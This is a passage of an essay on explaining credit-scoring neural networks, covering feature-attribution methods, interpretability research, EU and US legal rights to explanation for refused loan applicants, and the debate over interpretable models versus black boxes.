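Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose the score is $2x_1+x_2$ and an applicant has $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=3$. The slopes are 2 and 1, so a slope method ranks $x_1$ first. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 0.2 and 3, which ranks $x_2$ first. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Plain slopes agreed closely with averaged slopes, and slope times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The bank still has to choose which explanation to send the applicant, and it could pick the one most convenient for itself.

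*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports similar problems on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten attributes, but the agreement in their order was not statistically significant. Income raised the predicted risk of about half the applicants examined and lowered it for the rest. Pratama and Tseng treat this split as a sign of instability, but it need not be. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the average, so income should have opposite signs for people above and below the average.

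They also gave the scores to a small language model to turn into prose. In a case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk, although the scores showed them lowering it. An applicant would have no way of noticing the error.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how the coding of one attribute affects explanations. Grouping ages into bands changed KernelSHAP's score for age by more than its random variation in all six conditions, while at most 5.8% of predicted classes changed. The order of the attributes barely changed, so in this experiment the ranking was more robust than the individual scores.

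SHAP also has the near-duplicate problem that makes ARD's rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a model that was retrained 20 times, with income ranked as the top driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more basic limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and its average, as Ana's 5 and 20 add up to 25. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions,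 inferring the model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

An example with one attribute explains why. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the applicant has $x=0.5$, and the score is one of

$$f(x)=x, \qquad g(x)=\frac{4+5x-12x^2}{7}.$$

Both functions equal 0.5 at the applicant's value and average zero over the whole range, so both give a Shapley value of 0.5. But at $x=0.5$, $f$ has a slope of +1 and $g$ a slope of −1, so lowering $x$ slightly would reduce the applicant's risk under $f$ and increase it under $g$. Advice based only on the Shapley value would be the same in both cases, and therefore wrong in one of them.

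This worst-case result shows that the score alone cannot justify advice about what to change. It does not show that Shapley values mislead people about typical credit models, and the score of 0.5 is still correct as a comparison with the average. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead deciding what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. Here the bank could just evaluate the model at 0.4 and 0.6.

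### Replies to the theorem

*VARSHAP* (2025) attributes the problem to SHAP's dependence on the model's behaviour far from the case being explained, and proposes a more local score. That would help to tell $f$ from $g$, but purely local explanations also have limits. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. By this standard, neither slopes nor counterfactuals are informative if the model could be any differentiable function.

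Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations become informative when one knows the model is simple enough. Counterfactuals, for instance, become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In the one-attribute example, if the bank can guarantee that the second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, a Shapley value of 0.5 at $x=0.5$ implies a slope between 0.42 and 1.58, which rules out $g$. Any limit below 12/7 on the second derivative's size would guarantee that the slope is positive.

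ARD could be useful here, because an attribute with small first-layer weights has a nearly linear effect unless the output weights are very large. The second derivative of the network's score along input $i$ is at most $0.77\sum_j |v_j|\,w_{ij}^2$, which is about 0.08 for the earlier example of $10\tanh(0.1x)$. A low ARD score may therefore be better evidence that a local explanation of the attribute is trustworthy than that the attribute is unimportant. With 23 attributes, the bank would also have to limit the interactions between them.

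Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the bank can safely discard an attribute with a small average SHAP score if it shuffles each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores. They also construct a model in which, without this shuffling, an attribute's Shapley value is zero for every case in the data, although the model clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur.

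Others disagree about what to do in the meantime. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP provably lacks rigour, and they want to replace such methods with symbolic ones. The newsletter Mindful Modeler, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism" and treats the criticisms mostly as guidance for research. That seems reasonable for an analyst looking for errors, who can check each suggestion against the model, but an applicant usually can't make that check.

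### What the network calculates

Two networks can give every applicant the same probability and still reach it differently. Write $B=1$ for a large bill and $L=1$ for late payment. Both of these formulas reproduce Ana and Ben's table:

$$p = 0.25+0.10L-0.20B+0.40\,BL,$$
$$p = 0.25+0.10L+0.20B-0.40\,B(1-L).$$

A network using the upper formula lowers the risk score for a large bill but adds 40 points if the cardholder also pays late, whereas a network using the lower formula raises the score for a large bill but subtracts 40 points if the cardholder pays on time. Shapley values and counterfactuals depend only on the outputs, so they are identical for the two networks. The difference could matter for someone who is only a few days late, because the addition and the subtraction might take effect at different degrees of lateness.

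Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such internal steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, which mostly studies language models. A single unit in these models often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable. They also look for circuits, the connections through which features produce an output. Circuit tracing, a method from 2025, works roughly as follows.

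1. Train a replacement for parts of the network that expresses their activity through a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run one prompt and record which features are active, in which layer and at which position in the text.
3. Hold that set of active features fixed. The replacement is then linear, so the input to each feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, from the words of the prompt and from errors in the replacement.
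4. Remove the weak connections and label the remaining features, usually by looking at texts that activate them.
5. Change some features in the original network and check that its output changes as expected.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the internal features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. A ranking of the input words could not reveal this intermediate step, and the intervention is strong evidence that the model used it.

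Labelling features took a lot of human work, and researchers worked on automating it in 2026. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group features by their effects and have a language model describe each group. They recovered interpretable circuits on tasks people had already analysed, and found groups responsible for harmful advice from an 8-billion-parameter model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates labelling. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators.

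These methods still miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement can match the original's outputs while using a different algorithm, just as the alarm and discount networks match each other. They also describe small networks trained on a mathematical task. Researchers proposed one explanation of these networks in 2023, called it incomplete in 2024, and showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. Training the replacement for a 9-billion-parameter model can also take thousands of GPU hours.

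The bank's network is so small that it needs no replacement, and an analyst can inspect all five hidden units directly. But each unit mixes all 23 attributes, so what it detects may have no simple name.

### Why input scales do not suit language models

ARD works on the bank's records because input 7 is the same attribute for every cardholder. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The seventh token may be "not" in one prompt and "Tuesday" in another, so a scale for the seventh position would not describe any particular thing. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, but a scale for each number would not help much either, because individual numbers usually have no recognisable meaning.

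One could instead give each token in the vocabulary its own scale. This would rank identifiable inputs, but the effect of a token such as "not" depends almost entirely on the words around it. A lender whose model reads a customer's transactions in sequence would face the same difficulty.

Local methods can still score the words of a single prompt, though different methods don't agree very closely. For a network that classified news articles by topic, Krishna and colleagues found that most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words.

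### What a posterior adds

Most of these methods explain one trained network. A bank with a Bayesian neural network can repeat the explanation for each set of weights drawn from the posterior and see how much it varies. Suppose the Shapley value of Ana's bill averages 5 points but is positive in only 70 of 100 sampled networks. The bank should hesitate to give the large bill as a reason for refusing her. Because Shapley values are linear, their average over the samples equals the Shapley value of the averaged prediction, so the average explains the probability the bank used.

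The 100 networks are also useful for counterfactuals. With a small bill, Ana's average risk is 35%, below the 40% cut-off, but perhaps 20 of the networks would still put her above it. The bank could look for a change that gets her below the cut-off in at least 95 of them, which would be safer advice if it expects to retrain its model before she applies again.

The posterior covers only uncertainty about the weights, given the bank's choice of model and prior. It doesn't remove the ambiguity between $f$ and $g$, because a Shapley value can be the same in every sample without determining the slope. The posterior is least helpful for finding out what the network calculates. The samples might include both alarm and discount networks, but the two fit every record equally well, so their shares of the posterior would depend entirely on the prior.

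## What the law requires a lender to explain

A refused applicant may also have a legal right to an explanation. Mbuvha and colleagues claim that ARD helps lenders honour this "right to explanation", and cite a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman for the right itself. Scholars were still debating at the time whether European law contained it. The European Union's highest court has since ruled that it does, so whether ARD helps lenders honour the right now depends on what the explanation must contain.

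### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h) she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

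The word "explanation" appears in neither article but does appear in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't create rights. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. They took "the logic involved" to mean how the system works in general, which a company could describe before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

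An ARD ranking might have satisfied the first reading, because it describes how a network behaves over all cases. It satisfies the second much less well, since an applicant can hardly contest the lender's refusal with a list that is the same for everyone.

### Two rulings on credit scores

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who must give a loan applicant an explanation. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weighting, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court saw that if this argument were accepted, applicants could not get an explanation from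 either company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's account that lenders nearly always refused applicants with poor scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By the same reasoning, a bank probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the network recommends.

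The CJEU settled what a credit agency must disclose in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a question the SCHUFA ruling had left open. The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The court that was later asked to enforce that judgment saw clear signs that the agency's information was also wrong, because it showed CK to have very good credit despite the refusal.

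That second court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU asked for something simpler, and in some ways more demanding:

- Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result in their case.
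- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. The complexity of the calculation is no excuse.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- A national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- If the company pleads trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not exclude such information as a rule.

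The bank therefore could not meet its duty by publishing all 126 numbers in its network. The fourth point describes the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, and ARD does not produce one.

"Equal weighting" is the closest thing in either case to a relevance ranking. It compares the attributes in general but does not show how CK's own data affected her score. An ARD ranking would have told her more about which attributes mattered, but would not have shown this either. A ranking could still form part of a lawful answer, because the right also covers how the mechanism works. However, the lender must describe what it actually did, and a ranking that puts an attribute with a strong linear effect near the bottom could mislead the applicant about that.

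In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill, so lenders need to check the current text.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to explanation. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, entitles a person to a clear account of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main basis for that decision. The right covers decisions that rely on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

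Article 86 can apply even when a decision is not fully automated. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, which AlgoSoc takes to mean that the GDPR takes precedence. In lending, Article 86 therefore matters mainly when a loan officer makes a real decision with the network's help.

It is less clear when borrowers can use the right in Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording and date of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. So Article 86 formally applies now, but it depends on a classification that does not apply until then.

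Article 86's direct reference to Annex III doesn't seem to be enough for it to apply, although one could argue that it is. This is because, under another provision in the Omnibus, the Act applies to private operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A network that a bank uses in December 2026 fits that exemption, so the bank's borrowers probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. If the bank doesn't change the design significantly, they may not be able to in 2028 either.

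### Specific reasons under American law

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever method they use to decide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the reasons to be specific, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

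The Act also bars lenders from counting an applicant's sex or marital status against her, and Regulation B prohibits using either in credit scoring. An American bank could not lawfully use the 23-attribute network without removing at least those two inputs. Judging by Chen and Ye's results, removing them would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly.

An ARD ranking fits the format of an American refusal notice well. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Under the same commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. A list of the four top-ranked inputs, with no indication of whether each raised or lowered the score, would look like a normal notice.

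Choosing which reasons to give is difficult because they must be the ones that led to this applicant's refusal. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear scorecard, the second method compares $w_i x_i$ with its average $w_i\bar x_i$. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the difference is the attribute's Shapley value, so the method matches SHAP in that case but predates it by decades.

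The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders might use after-the-fact explanation methods, but they would have to be able to validate them. A law firm's commentary on JD Supra pointed out that buying a model from another company does not exempt a lender from these requirements.

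In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick reasons on its sample forms that did not accurately or specifically describe the real ones. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent money, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague a reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

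The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Refused applicants can still sue under the Act, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how their lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. In practice, applicants probably lose detail in the reasons they are given. A lender who wants to write "purchasing history" can now rely on the commentary's more permissive example, but must still name the right factor.

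### A letter to one refused applicant

Clara, an invented applicant, has asked the bank for a loan. The bank has removed gender and marital status from its network, and the network gives her a 44% probability of default. The cut-off is 40%, so the bank automatically refuses her. The table shows six entries in her record. Mbuvha and colleagues found the top four important in both of their ARD networks. The last column shows the network's prediction if the bank changes only that entry.

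| Attribute | Among the four top-ranked | Clara's record | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September repayment status | Yes | On time | Already at its best |
| July repayment status | Yes | On time | Already at its best |
| Credit limit | Yes | High, which lowers her risk | Higher with a lower limit |
| August payment | Yes | Below average | 43% with an average payment |
| April repayment status | No | Two months late | 37% if on time |
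| September bill | No | Close to her limit | 36% at half her limit |

With only the ranking to go on, the bank could write:

> We refused your application because our model predicted a high risk of default. The most relevant attributes in our model are your repayment status in September and July, your credit limit and the amount you paid in August.

Three of the four attributes counted in Clara's favour. The fourth hardly mattered, and a larger August payment would not have got her the loan. Every other refused applicant would get the same letter, and the bank could send it to everyone it approved. The letter would be roughly right for someone two months behind in September. Recent late payment probably causes many refusals, so a bank that checked a few letters might not notice the problem.

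By rerunning the network on altered copies of her record, the bank could write something better:

> The main reasons were your late payment in April and your September bill, which was close to your credit limit. If you had paid on time in April, or if your bill had been half your limit, our model would have put you below our cut-off.

This letter does not use ARD at all. The table compares the first letter with each legal requirement.

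| Law | Position in December 2026 | What Clara is entitled to | The ranking letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applies to automated refusals | How the bank used her data to reach the result | Describes the model in general and omits her result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably no effect on lenders before December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Might help with the system's role |
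| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force; both circulars withdrawn | The specific principal reasons for her refusal | Gives the wrong reasons |

The second letter should satisfy Regulation B. It also follows the CJEU's suggestion about varying the data, though the bank should add which of Clara's data it used. A simple scorecard would make the letter easier to write and check, but Clara's rights under the GDPR would be the same, since the duty depends on the decision being automated.

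### Where a ranking does help the lender

Lenders also have to explain their models to regulators and auditors, who are interested in the model as a whole. The AI Act's Annex IV lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain, including "the relevance of the different parameters". This requirement matches ARD's output more closely than any duty towards applicants does. The Omnibus postponed it, along with other rules, to December 2027, so lenders have time to choose a better measure to report beside the relevance scores, such as how much accuracy the model loses without each attribute.

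The GDPR also restricts lenders to personal data that is necessary, and the German law at issue in the SCHUFA case required scoring data to be "demonstrably relevant" to the probability being calculated. Relevance in this legal sense means predictive importance, which a high ARD score would not demonstrate if it resulted from min-max scaling. The lender could use the ARD ranking to decide which attributes to test first, then test them by retraining the model without them.

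If a protected attribute such as gender has a high relevance score in a test version of the network, the bank should investigate. A low score doesn't rule out a problem, because the network may still use the attribute heavily or rely on a proxy for it. In the United States, Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided that being 62 or older does not count against the applicant. A relevance score has no sign, so it can't show whether the network meets this condition. An auditor would have to change the ages in the records and see which way the predictions move.

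Comparing predictions between groups is a stronger check, but the bank needs to know who belongs to which group. Regulation B mostly bars American lenders from asking about sex or ethnicity outside home loans. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity but not gender. The Omnibus now lets providers and deployers of any AI system process special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the new provision for systems outside the high-risk class does not require anyone to check for bias.

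## The case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions, premise by premise

Even if the bank can write Clara an accurate letter, a critic may still object to its using a neural network at all. One can set out the objection as an argument with four premises:

1. High-stakes decisions need reasons that people can check.
2. Neural networks do not provide such reasons.
3. Explanations added after training cannot make up for the lack.
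4. Models that people can follow predict about as well.

The conclusion is that nobody should use neural networks for high-stakes decisions. Rudin comes closest to defending all four premises. The claim about accuracy matters as much as the rest. If interpretable models predicted much worse, giving up networks would cause more wrong refusals and missed diagnoses, and we would have to weigh that harm against the value of having reasons for decisions.

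### High-stakes decisions need reasons that people can check

Rudin's case for this premise is mostly practical. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 factors, which people type in. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 21% for the bank's 23 attributes and 3% for a rule with three inputs. A defendant who knows which entries counted is much more likely to find an error that affected the score.

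Reasons also help people account for facts outside the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to allow for it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job won't know how much to allow for it if nobody can tell how much the score already reflects the applicant's prospects.

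In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London argues that evidence that something works reliably can matter more than an explanation of why it works, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody understood when doctors adopted them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

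Plausible reasoning has misled doctors. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. Anyone could have checked this reasoning, but only the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that it was wrong, finding 63 deaths among 755 patients taking one of two such drugs, compared with 26 among 743 taking a placebo.

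London's argument is convincing when the person affected wants the outcome that the test measures, as in a drug trial that measures survival. A refused applicant wants a loan, while the bank wants to avoid losses. Even if the network is proven to predict well on average, she can't tell from that whether an error in her own record caused the refusal. A drug trial also compares what happens with and without the treatment, whereas a test on old loan records only compares predictions with outcomes.

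Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues instead that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision, and can often pursue those goals directly. This seems right for discrimination, since comparing predictions between groups is a better check than a relevance ranking. But direct tests find only the problems somebody thinks to test for.

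In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network had the highest AUC, 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. Sending these patients home because of their low predicted risk could have killed them.

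The test records contained the same pattern, so the network's accuracy on them could not reveal the danger. The researchers decided not to use the network. They could easily have tested how it responded to asthma, but they knew to worry about asthma only because they had read the rule. An ARD ranking would not have revealed the problem, because a relevance score does not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

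I would therefore limit the premise to decisions that people need to contest and decisions based on records that past treatment has shaped. The premise is weaker for tasks like choosing which scans a radiologist should read first, where a trial can measure the result directly.

### Neural networks do not provide such reasons

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates several meanings of "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the training method behaves, for instance that it always reaches the same solution.

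*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses these senses to classify 16 methods. It counts decision trees as simulatable, linear and additive models as decomposable, and nearest-neighbour methods, which judge a case by the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent.

A patient person could work through the bank network's 126 parameters by hand, so the network is simulatable in a weak sense. It is not decomposable, because each hidden unit mixes all 23 attributes. It isn't algorithmically transparent either, since training from different starting weights can produce different networks. ARD gives each input a number with a definite role in training, but the hidden units remain as hard to interpret as before. Lipton points out that linear models are not automatically more interpretable than networks, and nobody can simulate a linear model with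 thousands of inputs.

Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it. If so, publication would solve the problem with COMPAS, but the bank's network would still be too complex to interpret. Replacing the network with a scorecard would remove the complexity, but applicants would be no better off if the bank kept the scorecard secret.

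The premise also wrongly singles out neural networks, since the objection is really to complicated models of any kind. Boosted trees are not neural networks, but they can be just as hard to follow. Some neural networks are much easier to follow than the bank's. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that splits its hidden activity into separate features and gives them readable meanings. On seven datasets, its classification score was never more than 0.001 below that of an ordinary network. Its readability depends on whether those meanings are accurate, but it is at least a partial counterexample to the premise.

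### Explanations added afterwards cannot make up for the lack

Rudin presents a dilemma. If an explanation gives the same output as the network for every applicant, the bank could use the explanation and discard the network. If the explanation does not always match, it is wrong for some applicants, and nobody knows which ones. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten.

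Even when an explanation closely matches a black box's outputs, it may not use the same attributes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. In that case, the linear model would describe a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS calculated them.

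This dilemma applies to a second model offered as a full account of the first, but not to every statement about a trained network. For example, the bank told Clara that halving her September bill would have brought her below the cut-off. That is completely faithful to the network but could not replace it, and the bank can verify the statement by running the network once.

Rudin allows that explanations can help find faults. One neural network for reading hospital X-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even a black box with explanations, would have exposed this. Lipton notes that people also explain themselves after the fact, so a loan officer's stated reasons may not be what led to the decision.

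ARD does not fully escape the dilemma, even though it involves no second model. The scales are part of the fitted model, and changing them would change the weights, so a bank that reports a fitted scale of 0.8 for education is describing the network itself. But applicants and managers have little use for a constant from the training procedure. They want to know whether education influences the predictions more than age does, and an answer based on the scales can be wrong even when both scales are correct. Lampinen and Vehtari's eight equally important inputs, for example, received very different scores.

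ARD is also open to Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much. Rudin discusses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Similarly, ARD gives identical rankings for two networks that make opposite predictions. Reversing the signs of the bank's output weights and output bias changes every default probability $p$ to $1-p$. The priors are centred on zero, so the sign change does not affect them, and all 23 scales stay the same.

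How much of the premise holds depends on who receives the explanation. An analyst with access to the network can test each statement in the explanation against it, so the explanation can be quite useful to them. An applicant or a judge usually has to trust whoever ran the test, but they could do the calculation themselves if the model were a published scorecard.

### Interpretable models predict about as well

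Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain how it worked. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed no worse than the black boxes.

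Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When data are limited, many different models often predict about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably includes a simple one. The argument is plausible for loan default, which depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that aren't in the bank's records. It is less plausible where the inputs determine the outcome almost exactly.

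The evidence has become less favourable since Rudin wrote. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) publish full results for 99 model configurations on TabArena, the benchmark of 51 datasets that includes the Taiwanese cardholders. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the table, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed model's. It uses the tuned versions where they exist.

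| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Error reduction still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 861 | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 21% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17% |
| Neural network trained on each dataset (RealMLP) | 1,220 | 1,476 | 15% |
| Tabular foundation model (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,957 | – | 4% |

With default settings, the EBM performs as well as boosted trees. Tuning and combining many versions of each model helps the trees much more than the EBM, and they would then beat it in about 71% of comparisons. But Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. The last column implies that the trees' errors are only about 4% lower than the EBM's.

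Tabular foundation models are a bigger challenge to the premise. These neural networks have already trained on a huge number of tables, often synthetic. Given the bank's past records and a new applicant's attributes, such a model would predict whether the applicant will default, without further training. By these ratings, Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM in about 98% of comparisons, with errors roughly 17% lower. *TabTune* (2025) had reported a typical gain of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy for foundation models over boosted trees.

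ARD does not carry over easily to these models. Cheng and colleagues' own model, which came 11th, uses the same weights for every column of every table, so no group of weights is specific to age or education. Researchers are trying other ways to make foundation models readable. For example, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which takes a table as input and produces the curves of an additive model in one step.

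Averages over 51 datasets can hide what matters to a lender, so the next table gives results on individual datasets from Erickson and colleagues, again for tuned and combined models. The results date from 2025, and newer models may have beaten some of the best scores.

| Dataset | Linear | EBM | Best individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| German credit (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
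| Is this a good customer? (AUC) | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Amazon employee access (AUC) | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| Airfoil noise (error, lower is better) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

On the three customer and credit datasets, the EBM is within 0.009 of the best model, and the gaps are no larger than the variation between test splits. The Taiwanese data gave a similar result. On the airfoil data, the EBM's error is 80% higher than the best model's. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when high-order interactions dominate, that is, when the effect of one input depends on several others at once.

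A bank also can't know in advance which interpretable model will suit its data. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for formulas usually predicted quantities best, but the methods had no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes.

Even an additive model may be less readable than its defenders suggest. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM plots are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative is a sum of 15 smooth hills or valleys, each over a pair of inputs. For predicting bicycle rentals, its error was 66, much higher than the 49 of an EBM with pairwise terms but lower than the 100 of an EBM without them. For predicting diabetes from a health survey, its AUC was 0.824, slightly below the EBM's 0.831 and about the same as logistic regression's 0.825.

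Another difficulty is that additive models that fit equally well can have clearly different curves, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes. The bank can read exactly what its chosen model does, but it should be careful about treating the curves as facts about borrowers.

The premise is much weaker for images and text. A model that fits one curve per pixel cannot identify a bird that might appear anywhere in a photograph. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, call restricting machine learning to interpretable models "often a severe limitation" and propose explaining black boxes instead. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, accept that deep learning leads in computer vision but still think an accurate and interpretable model is nearly always available.

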